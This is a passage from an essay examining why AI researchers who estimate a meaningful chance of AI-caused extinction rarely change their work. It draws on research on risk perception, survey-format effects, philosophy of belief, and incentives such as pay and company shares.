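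People can also become more afraid of an action as it approaches. In another experiment, nine students agreed to tell a joke to their class a week later for $1, and six backed out when the time came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. A researcher considering a move into AI safety may likewise fear next week's awkward conversation with a supervisor more than a catastrophe decades away, and so decide against it.

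### Statistics without worry

Elke Weber, one of the psychologists behind *Risk as Feelings*, used the theory in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) to explain why the public was so calm about global warming. She argued that people come to feel at risk through personal experience or statistical descriptions, and that experience is much more effective. Most people knew of global warming only from descriptions of delayed, abstract and uncertain consequences. These aroused little worry, and people who aren't worried rarely take precautions. Weber linked this to construal-level theory, arguing that abstract ideas have few emotional associations. The sacrifices needed to limit warming, by contrast, were immediate, concrete and unpleasant.

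Experience can also be falsely reassuring when the danger is rare. Weber and two colleagues let people choose between a deck in which every card won $9 and one in which nine cards in ten won $10 and the rest won nothing. When a chart showed the odds, 72% preferred the certain $9. When people had to discover the odds by turning over cards, only 24% did. Weber attributes this to people giving most weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include the rare one.

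Weber gives the example of vaccination. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure after the vaccine, and some refuse it. Doctors know the same figure but also remember thousands of children who were fine. AI researchers are more like the doctors, since many have trained hundreds of models and seen nothing terrible happen. Such experience is good evidence about vaccines but much weaker evidence about HLMI, which nobody has trained yet. Human extinction would also leave no one to learn from it.

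Weber doubted that making people more worried would be enough. When Argentine farmers in one study saw a forecast of bad weather, they became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. If people have a limited capacity for worry, AI researchers may have used up much of theirs on false information, the most common concern in the author survey.

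People may also stop after a single precaution because it relieves their worry. Farmers who could store grain, for example, were less likely to irrigate or insure their crops. Similarly, a worried AI researcher might sign an open letter, feel better and do nothing else. However, a farmer with one form of protection has less need of another, so the farmers could have made these choices without worry playing a part.

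Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made an early attempt to apply this research to human extinction in a 2008 essay on cognitive biases and global risks. Among many other findings on errors of judgment, he described the experiments by Finucane and colleagues and discussed how little feelings depend on the number of victims. In one study, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, perhaps because they all pictured one exhausted bird. Yudkowsky suspected that extinction also puts people in a different frame of mind, in which someone who would never hurt a child can wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

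The essay contained no new experiments. Most of the studies it drew on tested students or members of the public, who may be more easily swayed by feeling than people who study a danger professionally.

### Are experts exempt?

Weber gave a reason to think experts rely less on feeling when they judge danger. Climate scientists worried more about climate change than the public did, and Weber attributed this partly to their training, which leads them to rely more on analysis and statistics. AI researchers also work with probabilities every day, so by this argument they should be able to act on a risk estimate without first feeling dread.

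In a review of research on the affect heuristic, Slovic (2007) describes a test of this view with members of the British Toxicology Society. They quickly rated 30 chemicals from bad to good, then judged the risk of a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Such risks should all be very low, so the ratings should hardly matter. But 95 of the 97 toxicologists saw more risk in the chemicals they had rated as worse, and the median correlation between rating and judged risk was −0.50.

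The toxicologists may have had scientific reasons, however. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a 1994 survey of the same society, which received 312 replies. Only 32% agreed that carcinogens that damage genes have a threshold dose, below which they cause no tumours. Toxicologists who don't believe in a threshold would judge a trace of a carcinogen more dangerous than a trace of aspirin, and would also rate the carcinogen as worse because of what they know about it. The order of the questions may have strengthened the correlation too, since people who have just called a chemical bad may want to be consistent.

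Toxicologists' views of chemicals also seem to vary with where they work. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found differences between Americans in industry, universities and government. Slovic and colleagues report that 22% of those in industry thought that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can reasonably be expected to cause it in humans, compared with 49% in universities and 53% in government. In Britain the gap was smaller, at 30% in industry and 39% in universities.

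One would expect this if people who like chemicals see less danger in them, but an employer's interests could have the same effect. Neither explanation easily fits all the British answers, because academics were also considerably more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in suntanning, which has little to do with the chemical business. Part of the difference may arise because women, who gave higher ratings to almost every hazard, made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry group. Slovic and colleagues warn that they could not separate these causes.

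Another study that Slovic describes provides clearer evidence for the prediction about dread. Experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists considered whether to discharge a patient called Mr Jones. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. Of those told that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing one, only 21% refused. In follow-up studies, the version with 100 patients brought to mind frightening images of violent people, while the percentage brought to mind one person who would probably harm nobody.

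The same number led to twice as many refusals within the same profession when its wording brought a frightening image to mind. The author survey asked for percentages, the less frightening format. A more frightening version isn't obvious, since "5 out of every 100 worlds like ours" doesn't bring anybody to mind. The clinicians also had much less to lose from their decision than an AI researcher would have from changing careers.

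Familiarity may matter more than training. Slovic describes research in which financial analysts judged the risk and return of stocks. With unfamiliar stocks, they seemed to rely on a general impression, and expected the stocks they thought were good to have both high returns and low risk. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, consistent with finance theory. AI researchers are very familiar with current systems, but HLMI is closer to an unfamiliar stock. Their expertise may therefore protect them from the affect heuristic much more when they judge whether a model will give false answers than when they judge whether a future one will end humanity.

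### Distance and feeling

Distance might affect how people act by changing which of their attitudes matters most. In experiments published in 2016, Adrian Brügger, Thomas Morton and Suraje Dessai had people focus on climate change as something either near or distant. People's willingness to act depended more on their scepticism about climate change when they focused on it as distant, and more on their fear of it when they focused on it as near.

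If AI researchers are similar, someone who expects HLMI in the 2050s will be guided mostly by doubts about the argument, such as whether engineers will solve the problem during normal development. Someone who expects it in three years will be guided more by fear. Shorter timelines would then affect researchers who are already afraid much more than those who are not, so an average across all researchers could hide the effect.

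One advantage of this explanation is that it doesn't rely on distance making people think more abstractly, an effect that has turned out to be very small. But Brügger and colleagues measured people's fear without manipulating it. People who fear climate change probably also know more about it or care more about the environment, and either could make them willing to act.

### Does fear help, and does it come first?

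Even if dread moves people to act, what they do may not be useful. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1953 experiment in which a very frightening message about dental hygiene led people to avoid the subject afterwards. In another experiment, visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film cut down on smoking more than the others, but were less willing to have an X-ray. Unlike smoking less, which could only help, an X-ray could bring bad news. For an AI researcher, reading more about catastrophic risk is a little like having the X-ray. Fright could easily put off the interested researchers in Gates's interviews who still needed to learn more.

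A deeper objection is that feelings may follow from beliefs, and Loewenstein and colleagues accept that they often do. A researcher who expects leading companies to solve the problem will feel little dread and see little reason to change jobs. The lack of dread would then result from the researcher's beliefs and wouldn't by itself explain the failure to act. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has described how his feelings changed along with his work, but a personal account can't settle whether the feeling or the belief came first.

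To show that feelings have an effect of their own, experimenters have to change them without giving people any relevant information. People who read sad newspaper articles, for example, gave higher estimates of the risk of death from unrelated causes, such as floods and disease. In a second version of the joke experiment, half of the 62 students first watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining*. Of these, 6% agreed to tell a joke the following week, compared with 33% of the others. The film contained no information about telling jokes, so the fear itself seems to have changed their decisions.

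These effects are not very consistent. An earlier study found that a bad mood strengthens the inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit. Efendic and colleagues measured people's existing moods and found that the relation was slightly stronger among those who felt good. They also mention newer research in which judgments of risk depended more on what people could recall than on how they felt.

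The experiments also concern fears that last minutes, or at most a week. An AI researcher's choice of work lasts for years, long enough for a brief fear to fade and for settled beliefs to guide the choice instead. If researchers don't really expect that AI might kill everyone, that is enough to explain their lack of dread.

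## The view that the stated risk was never a working belief

Somebody can answer "5%" on a questionnaire without having thought about the question before or ever using the number again. If most respondents to the 2023 author survey did this, there is little gap between belief and action to explain, because they held the belief only while filling in the survey. Their answers could still be honest, since a researcher who thinks catastrophe is "possible but unlikely" has to turn that phrase into a number to answer the survey, and 5% is a natural choice.

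In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described an exchange between a New York Times journalist and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The journalist had asked Khan how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalled it, Khan said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low risk. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said it did not and suggested "maybe like 15%". Few people who really believed there was a 15% chance that everyone would die would call themselves optimists.

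### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also has experimental evidence that such numbers can be very unstable. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the risks to humanity. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The graduates' median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts.

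The institute then asked people from the same sample the question in another way. It first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
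|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first answer fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance to about 270. Only somebody who believed the 2% figure would have an excellent reason to reconsider their work.

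The lower answers may not be the true beliefs, however. The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, and the examples may have pulled the answers down. The median for extinction from any cause was suspiciously close to the 1-in-10-million example. When the institute later removed the lowest examples, Karger said, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and used the listed numbers to express it.

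Odds are also easy to misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may judge likelihood by the size of the second number, and so think that a 1-in-700 chance is greater than a 1-in-500 chance. But percentages are also a problem for very small risks because they require decimals. For example, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%.

The experiment therefore suggests that many of these graduates had no stable probability of extinction. That is a reason not to treat 5% as their considered view, but it doesn't show that they were secretly confident of survival.

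AI researchers might respond differently to the odds format, which Karger's team had not tried on experts or superforecasters as of September 2024. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. Lowering the researchers' 5% by a factor of only 1,000 would give 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

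*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critical post from November 2025, uses the experiment as evidence that wording can distort surveys of AI experts. One of the panel's researchers replied that the experiment showed that very low probabilities are hard to measure, which is a different problem from question wording. The distinction is fair, but the 5% figure is still in doubt, because the dispute is about whether researchers' real estimates are very low.

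The author survey also shows signs of instability. The same critic points out that its median date for advanced AI moved by 69 years when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but a researcher at the institute considers this debatable.

Answers to the questions about extinction were also inconsistent. Grace lists three versions, which the team assigned to respondents at random. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI advances would ever cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, 5% for the chance of this within 100 years, and 10% for the chance that it would happen because humans could not control AI. The third outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. People tend to answer in round numbers,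 so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, but a group with settled probabilities probably wouldn't shift in that direction.

### Grace's defence

Grace sees the similar results across versions as a sign that the finding is robust, and they are good evidence that the 5% figure doesn't depend on one particular phrasing. But every version asked for percentages, so we can't tell from these results how respondents would answer if asked for odds.

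In response to the odds experiment, she finds it hard to see how a person with a tiny probability in mind would arrive at 5%. Somebody who thought the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of those answers stood for minuscule risks too. She adds that the effect is extreme, that she knows of only one study that has found it, and that the lower answers might be the less reliable.

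This works well against the idea that researchers hold a precise, tiny probability and report it badly, but less well against the idea that they hold no probability. A person who starts with "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" has no reason to choose 1% over 5%, or even over Khan's 15%.

Grace's second reply is that people with a special interest in AI risk did not inflate the result, since respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The lowest option for how much they had thought about the topic came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this".

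This result is the survey's best defence against the charge of biased participation, but it is also among the best reasons to doubt that the typical respondent held a working belief. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everybody else, at least some of them must have made up their answer on the spot. Such an answer is unlikely to have influenced their choice of work beforehand, and may not influence it afterwards. Severin Field's finding that many AI experts are unfamiliar with basic safety concepts supports the same doubt.

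Her third reply partly restores her case. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave similar or slightly higher probabilities. If 5% were only a confused way of saying "almost never", we would expect people who had thought it over to give lower numbers, and these respondents didn't. They may have thought about the subject because it already worried them, in which case their answers don't show how reflection would affect everyone else. Even so, the claim that the number is meaningless is least plausible for them. About one respondent in ten, or nearly 300 researchers, chose the top category, which was for people with a particular interest in the subject.

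Some experts' estimates also change little after long arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to change the views of specialists or superforecasters. The largest change Karger described in the interview was among AI experts, whose median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. That halving is substantial but far smaller than a factor of 600,000. The comparison is inexact because these experts weren't given the odds format. They had also volunteered to spend months forecasting catastrophes, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in such risks. The typical published machine learning researcher probably has less firm opinions.

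More recent forecasts suggest that experts can give small probabilities when they want to. In May and June 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The experts gave higher estimates for longer periods and faster progress, as they should, rather than answering 5% to every question. This consistency may come partly from seeing related questions together, since someone who has written 1% for 2050 can hardly write less for 2100.

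### The University College London survey

We might expect researchers who really believed there was a 5% chance of extinction to mention it when asked what worries them. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveying more than 4,000 AI researchers from University College London in June and July 2024. They argue that surveys that treat researchers as forecasters, asking them for the probability of extinction, hide uncertainty and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. So they included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand.

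Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). No worry dominated, so a low share partly reflects the number of different worries.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group (4.0%) worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Another 1.0% of answers concerned humans losing their agency or purpose to machines. An answer could belong to up to three categories, but even if none of these overlapped, the total would be 8.4%, less than malicious use alone.

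A researcher can consistently give extinction a 5% probability and worry most about something else. They may be nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation in the next few years, and think there is one chance in twenty that it eventually kills everyone. The nearly certain harm naturally comes to mind first, just as a homeowner may worry about the mortgage every month and still insure the house against fire. The share of people who name a worry also can't be converted into a probability. If every AI researcher put extinction at 5%, the share who named it as their greatest worry could be anything from none to all of them. The author survey found the same pattern within one sample, since its respondents also put false information at the top of their concerns.

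The result still counts somewhat against the idea that 5% is a working belief. Somebody who multiplied probability by harm would find it hard to rank misinformation above a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar problem with a question that did not make respondents choose a single worry. Only 9% thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought that the benefits were greater or that the two balanced. Someone could hold this view and still believe in a 5% chance of extinction if they expected extraordinary benefits, but it seems more likely that most respondents had today's AI in mind and did not consider extinction.

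Of the respondents who considered artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. One would expect this difference if the worry depended on other beliefs, although 5% is still a small minority.

The two surveys also had different response rates. Grace gives 15% for her own and 4% for the London one. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 5,318 finished, and they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of those invited. In Grace's survey, 15% of the people contacted answered at least one question and 14% finished. The fairest comparison is therefore between completion rates, which were about 14% for Grace's survey and 5% for the London one.

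The higher response rate makes it less likely that unusual volunteers distorted the result, and Grace's team paid respondents while the London team did not. The London survey also drew on a broader population, including social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other fields. But differences in response rates can't explain much of the gap between 5% and 3%, because the two figures are answers to different questions.

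### What it takes to believe something

Whether researchers believe their own risk estimates is a separate question from whether those estimates are reliable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such probabilities may be only guesses, and Grace agrees that the survey's forecasts are unlikely to be very reliable. But people can believe a guess and act on it, as when someone who guesses that it will rain takes an umbrella. Philosophers disagree about what believing such an estimate involves.

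The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* that the strength of a belief is how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that this strength is the intensity of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about what they most take for granted. On this account, a researcher who feels no dread of AI may still believe in the danger.

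Ramsey showed how conduct could reveal a probability with the example of a traveller at a crossroads, who thinks one road is probably right and sees somebody across the fields who could give directions. Let *p* be the probability that the traveller's choice is right, *r* the value of taking the right road, *w* the value of taking the wrong one, and *c* the cost of walking over to ask. Asking guarantees the right road, so it is worth *r* − *c*. Carrying on without asking is worth *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. If *c* is the largest cost the traveller would accept, the two are equal, and so

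p = 1 − c / (r − w)

Suppose taking the wrong road would waste two hours. A traveller who would walk at most 12 minutes to ask for directions is 90% confident of having the right road. A traveller who wouldn't walk even one minute is more than 99% confident, even if they claim to be less sure.

A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance is like the traveller who is 90% confident, but with far more at stake. On Ramsey's account, if the researcher changes nothing and won't spend even an afternoon finding out whether the danger is real, either their real degree of belief is lower than 10% or their other beliefs and aims make their present job the best choice. The formula assumes that the stranger knows the way and that the traveller can change roads, but the researcher may think that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, or that one person's efforts would change nothing. In that case,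 inaction shows only that the researcher thinks the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the expected effect of acting, is small.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues that there may be no definite answer to whether someone believes what they sincerely say. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he distinguishes a sincere judgment, which happens at a moment, from a belief, which is a broad pattern in how a person acts, reacts and reasons. One of his examples is a professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but is regularly surprised when Black students say something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks she is somewhere between believing that the races are equally intelligent and not believing it.

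A researcher could be in between in the same way, ready to defend the 10% estimate over dinner but never thinking of it when choosing a project or advising a student. On this account, finding out which parts of the pattern are present is more useful than asking whether the researcher "really" believes the estimate. The account describes the gap well but doesn't explain why some parts of the pattern are missing.

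One possible explanation is habit. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, a driver learns that a bridge on the way to work is closed, but sets off towards it the next morning out of habit. The driver's judgment is sound, and a reminder is enough to correct the mistake. If researchers were like the driver, regular reminders of what they had said about AI should change what they do.

Tamar Szabó Gendler, a philosopher at Yale, would say that the researcher does believe in the risk but also has a second, conflicting mental state. *Alief and Belief* (2008) describes visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon who believe they are safe but tremble anyway, because they have an "alief", an automatic and habitual response, that they are in danger. The AI researcher would believe that AI is dangerous but have an alief that it is harmless, trained by daily work with models that crash or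 make silly mistakes. Vivid demonstrations or practice in imagining the danger might help, but more arguments would do little, since the researcher already accepts them.

Alief explains flinches better than it explains career choices. The visitors tremble but still walk out over the canyon, because they decide deliberately, based on what they believe. A researcher who spends months choosing between two jobs also has plenty of time to act on belief rather than habit. Alief could more easily explain why a researcher never considers changing jobs.

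Eliezer Yudkowsky offers the least charitable interpretation in a 2007 essay, *Belief in Belief*, named after an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Yudkowsky borrows Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors offer to look for it, listen for its breathing, or throw flour into the air to find its outline, he says that it is invisible, that it makes no sound, and that flour passes through it. To have these excuses ready, he must already expect every test to find an empty garage. He believes that he ought to believe in the dragon, or that it is good to, but he doesn't believe in it.

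Similarly, a researcher might say 10% because thoughtful people in the field give such numbers, while expecting a normal future. This is hard to distinguish from sincere belief, because someone who sincerely believes in a 10% risk also expects a normal future, with a probability of 90%. Paying into a pension or starting a ten-year project is sensible in either case. Belief in belief is much easier to detect in someone who claims to be certain of disaster.

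### Tests of a working belief

A bet is the traditional way to test whether people believe what they say, but someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which is a good deal for a borrower who thinks AI will probably end the world before the loan is due.

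Such a bet is a poor test of a researcher whose estimate is 10%. Suppose the researcher would normally borrow $1,000 for 20 years at 3% interest and repay about $1,806. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before the loan falls due, the researcher should be willing to promise $1,806 / 0.9, or about $2,007. That raises the interest rate only from 3% to about 3.5%, and people accept a difference of half a percentage point for many ordinary reasons.

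Bets on events in the next few years would be easier to settle, but they may not separate believers from sceptics either. People who disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe can still make nearly the same bets about the near future. Karger described a project in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Some put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and others at about 0.1%. Even the most informative question that they could settle by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

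An easy way to test whether AI researchers have a working belief about the risk of catastrophe would be to change the format of the question. Someone could ask them for a percentage, ask again some weeks later for odds, and then ask whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than rolling a one with a twenty-sided die. Researchers with a working belief near 5% should give roughly the same answer each time. If a researcher's answers vary by a factor of thousands, there is no particular estimate for their conduct to contradict.

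To test whether researchers' stated risk affects their decisions, one would need a choice that doesn't require them to leave a job, learn a new field or disappoint a supervisor. An experimenter could give each researcher $1,000 to divide among several AI research projects, some of them on preventing catastrophe, and describe what each project could achieve with the money. If researchers who put the risk at 10% gave much more to the safety projects than colleagues who put it at 0.1% and rated the projects' chances just as highly, the stated risk would be influencing at least some of their choices. Their decision to stay in the same job would then need a different explanation.

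## The view that reasons and incentives keep researchers at their work

A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, dread that outcome, and still keep the same job. Staying may be the right decision if switching would achieve less. Or researchers may stay for the pay, the status and the pleasure of the work, and these can distort their judgment of what switching would achieve. People often call both kinds of reason "incentives", but a researcher who stays after correctly judging that switching would achieve less hasn't made a mistake.

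### Why carrying on can be reasonable

One researcher contributes only a little to a large field, and may contribute even less after switching to AI safety. Someone who has spent ten years on medical imaging knows very little about how to detect deception in a language model, so they would start again as a beginner. It may also be too early to make progress, if the systems that will pose the danger don't exist yet and will work differently from today's.

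The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called this last problem "nearsightedness". The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may find that they chose the wrong risk, or the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI.

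A made-up example shows how this can affect a career. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, whenever advanced AI arrives. Two years of safety work would remove one ten-millionth of that risk, provided the work applies to the systems that turn out to matter. (At that rate, 10,000 such researchers would together remove a thousandth of it.) If *a* is the chance that the work applies, and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of lives saved is

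0.10 × (1 / 10,000,000) × 8,000,000,000 × a = 80a

The researcher's current work on medical imaging would save 10 lives in the same two years, so switching is better only if *a* is above one in eight. Finally, suppose that the chance that today's safety work applies halves with every ten years of further AI progress.

| Years until the systems that matter | Chance that today's work applies | Expected lives saved by switching | Better choice |
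|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6% | 5 | Stay |
| 30 | 12.5% | 10 | Either |
| 20 | 25% | 20 | Switch |
| 10 | 50% | 40 | Switch |
| 4 | 76% | 61 | Switch |

The researcher's risk estimate is 10% in every row. A life saved in forty years counts as much as one saved next year, and the nearer danger need not be any more concrete or frightening. Yet an observer would see someone who professes a grave risk for years, does nothing about it while it is far away, and changes jobs when it comes close. Psychological distance is supposed to explain this pattern, but a researcher with no bias would show it too. The same reasoning could explain why, in Vael Gates's interviews, researchers with shorter timelines were more interested in alignment work.

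The timeline matters only if the other numbers fall within a certain range. If the researcher could remove a millionth of the risk, switching would save 50 lives even on a forty-year timeline, so they should switch at once. If they could remove only a billionth, they should never switch, because doing so would save less than one life on any timeline. Two sensible people who agree on the risk and the timeline can therefore disagree about whether to switch because they have different estimates of how much one person can achieve, which nobody seems to know even to within a factor of a thousand.

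The example does count against the simplest excuse, that one person's effect is too small to matter. A ten-millionth of a 10% risk still amounts to 80 lives, and counting future generations makes the number much larger. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken this larger claim, because anyone who thinks the world will stay very dangerous should expect less future to save. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, for example, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, compared with 99 if the risk were 1%. This objection doesn't affect the 80 lives, because they all belong to people alive today.

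Uncertainty about dates also weakens the case for waiting. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will have transformative effects, and that taking this seriously changes how a person can best contribute. Suppose the researcher in the example thinks the systems that matter are probably forty years away, but gives a 10% chance to four years. Switching would then save 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 61 lives in expectation, or about 10.6, slightly more than staying. Respondents to the 2023 author survey, taken together, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within about four years. Researchers who wait because they think AI is decades away may be ignoring the chance they themselves give to an earlier arrival.

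### What a patient researcher would do in the meantime

Ord argued in a 2014 essay that nearsightedness applies mainly to specific research, and that other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they are done. A field heading in the wrong direction gains most from changing course soon, and someone who retrains early has more years to use the new skills. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later, and that work of this kind could be ten times as valuable as ordinary effort. Money and influence also keep their value, because people can put them towards whatever turns out to matter. Some deep research may also have to start early because each stage depends on the one before, though Ord was least certain about this.

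So these reasons for delay excuse researchers from doing technical safety research now, but not from learning the subject, saving money for it or encouraging students to take it up, since none of these requires a correct guess about how HLMI will work. If most inactive researchers were delaying for Ord's reasons, many of them should be preparing in these ways. Gates's follow-up found little sign of this. Only 15% reported any new action in their work, although a researcher could set money aside without counting that as a change in their work.

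Researchers at the leading AI companies are more likely to say that they can do the most good where they are. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, makes this case in detail while giving a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's future. He argues that companies are unusually well placed to study the alignment of the most advanced models and publish the results, to demonstrate alarming behaviour, and to set an example for the industry. An alignment plan written outside the companies also stays abstract until somebody tries to carry it out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a related reason for working in the field at all, which is that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

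By default, however, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is doing, including speeding up the race. Carlsmith accepts this and thinks the benefits are probably greater, but is less sure than he would like to be. The argument can justify the work of someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but an engineer who makes the next model cheaper to train needs a different defence.

### Pay, status and the pleasure of the work

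Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that owning shares in an AI company can affect an employee. It might bias them, so that they misjudge a safety test because a bad result would cost them money. Or, without being biased, they might judge the test correctly and still prefer what is best for a shareholder to what is best for the world.

Self-interest can explain much of the inaction, even if researchers aren't biased. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example cares only about their own survival, and would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Two years of safety work would lower their own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by at most one in 100 million, which at the same rate is worth at most ten cents to them. Any pay cut would be far larger, and one commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Almost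 all the benefit of one person's safety work goes to other people, so a selfish researcher could be very afraid of AI and still have no reason to change jobs.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants, usually by examining unwelcome arguments more strictly than welcome ones, and it is hard to notice in oneself. In the discussion below Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgment, and that they might never have thought about it when arguing internally for something commercially costly. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. The employee agreed that this was a risk but said other pressures mattered much more, including friends and colleagues, a secure high-status job, and the wish not to hurt anyone's feelings. University researchers don't have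 the shares, but they face most of these other pressures.

A researcher's identity can also be at stake. Someone who concludes that their field may kill everyone has to reconsider the value of twenty years of their own work, and finding a flaw in the argument is much more comfortable. The work is also absorbing. At his 1954 security hearing, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Training a more capable model is a hard problem with quick and measurable results, while safety research often lacks an agreed test of success, so a researcher could prefer training models regardless of pay.

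Motivated reasoning doesn't seem to affect AI researchers mainly by making them deny the danger. If it did, those with the most to lose from acknowledging the danger should see the least of it, as happened with industry toxicologists, who judged chemicals less dangerous than their university colleagues did. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that every participant from a frontier company took seriously the possibility of AI that automates AI research, and all of them reported regular discussions of it at work. The academics had often given it little thought. One doctoral student said, "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem."

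The study attributes the difference to culture, incentives and closeness to the newest systems. People at AI companies might also have a commercial reason to emphasise danger, since a dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one. But motivated reasoning could instead affect what researchers decide to do about the risk. A researcher who believes that their own employer is the careful one can accept the risk estimate and still stay in the job with a good conscience. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a sincere and well-informed person in the same position might say the same things.

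Sometimes researchers have both a reason and an incentive to make the same choice. A well-paid researcher can say that they are gathering money for safety work, which Ord recommends doing early. Another Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that the company matches share donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their holdings. This employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half. A colleague who gives the same justification but has made no pledge and has no plan for the money is easier to suspect of wanting to be rich.

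### If we stop, others will build it

Many researchers defend their work by appealing to competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. On this view, a laboratory or country that stops on its own gives up its influence and makes nobody safer.

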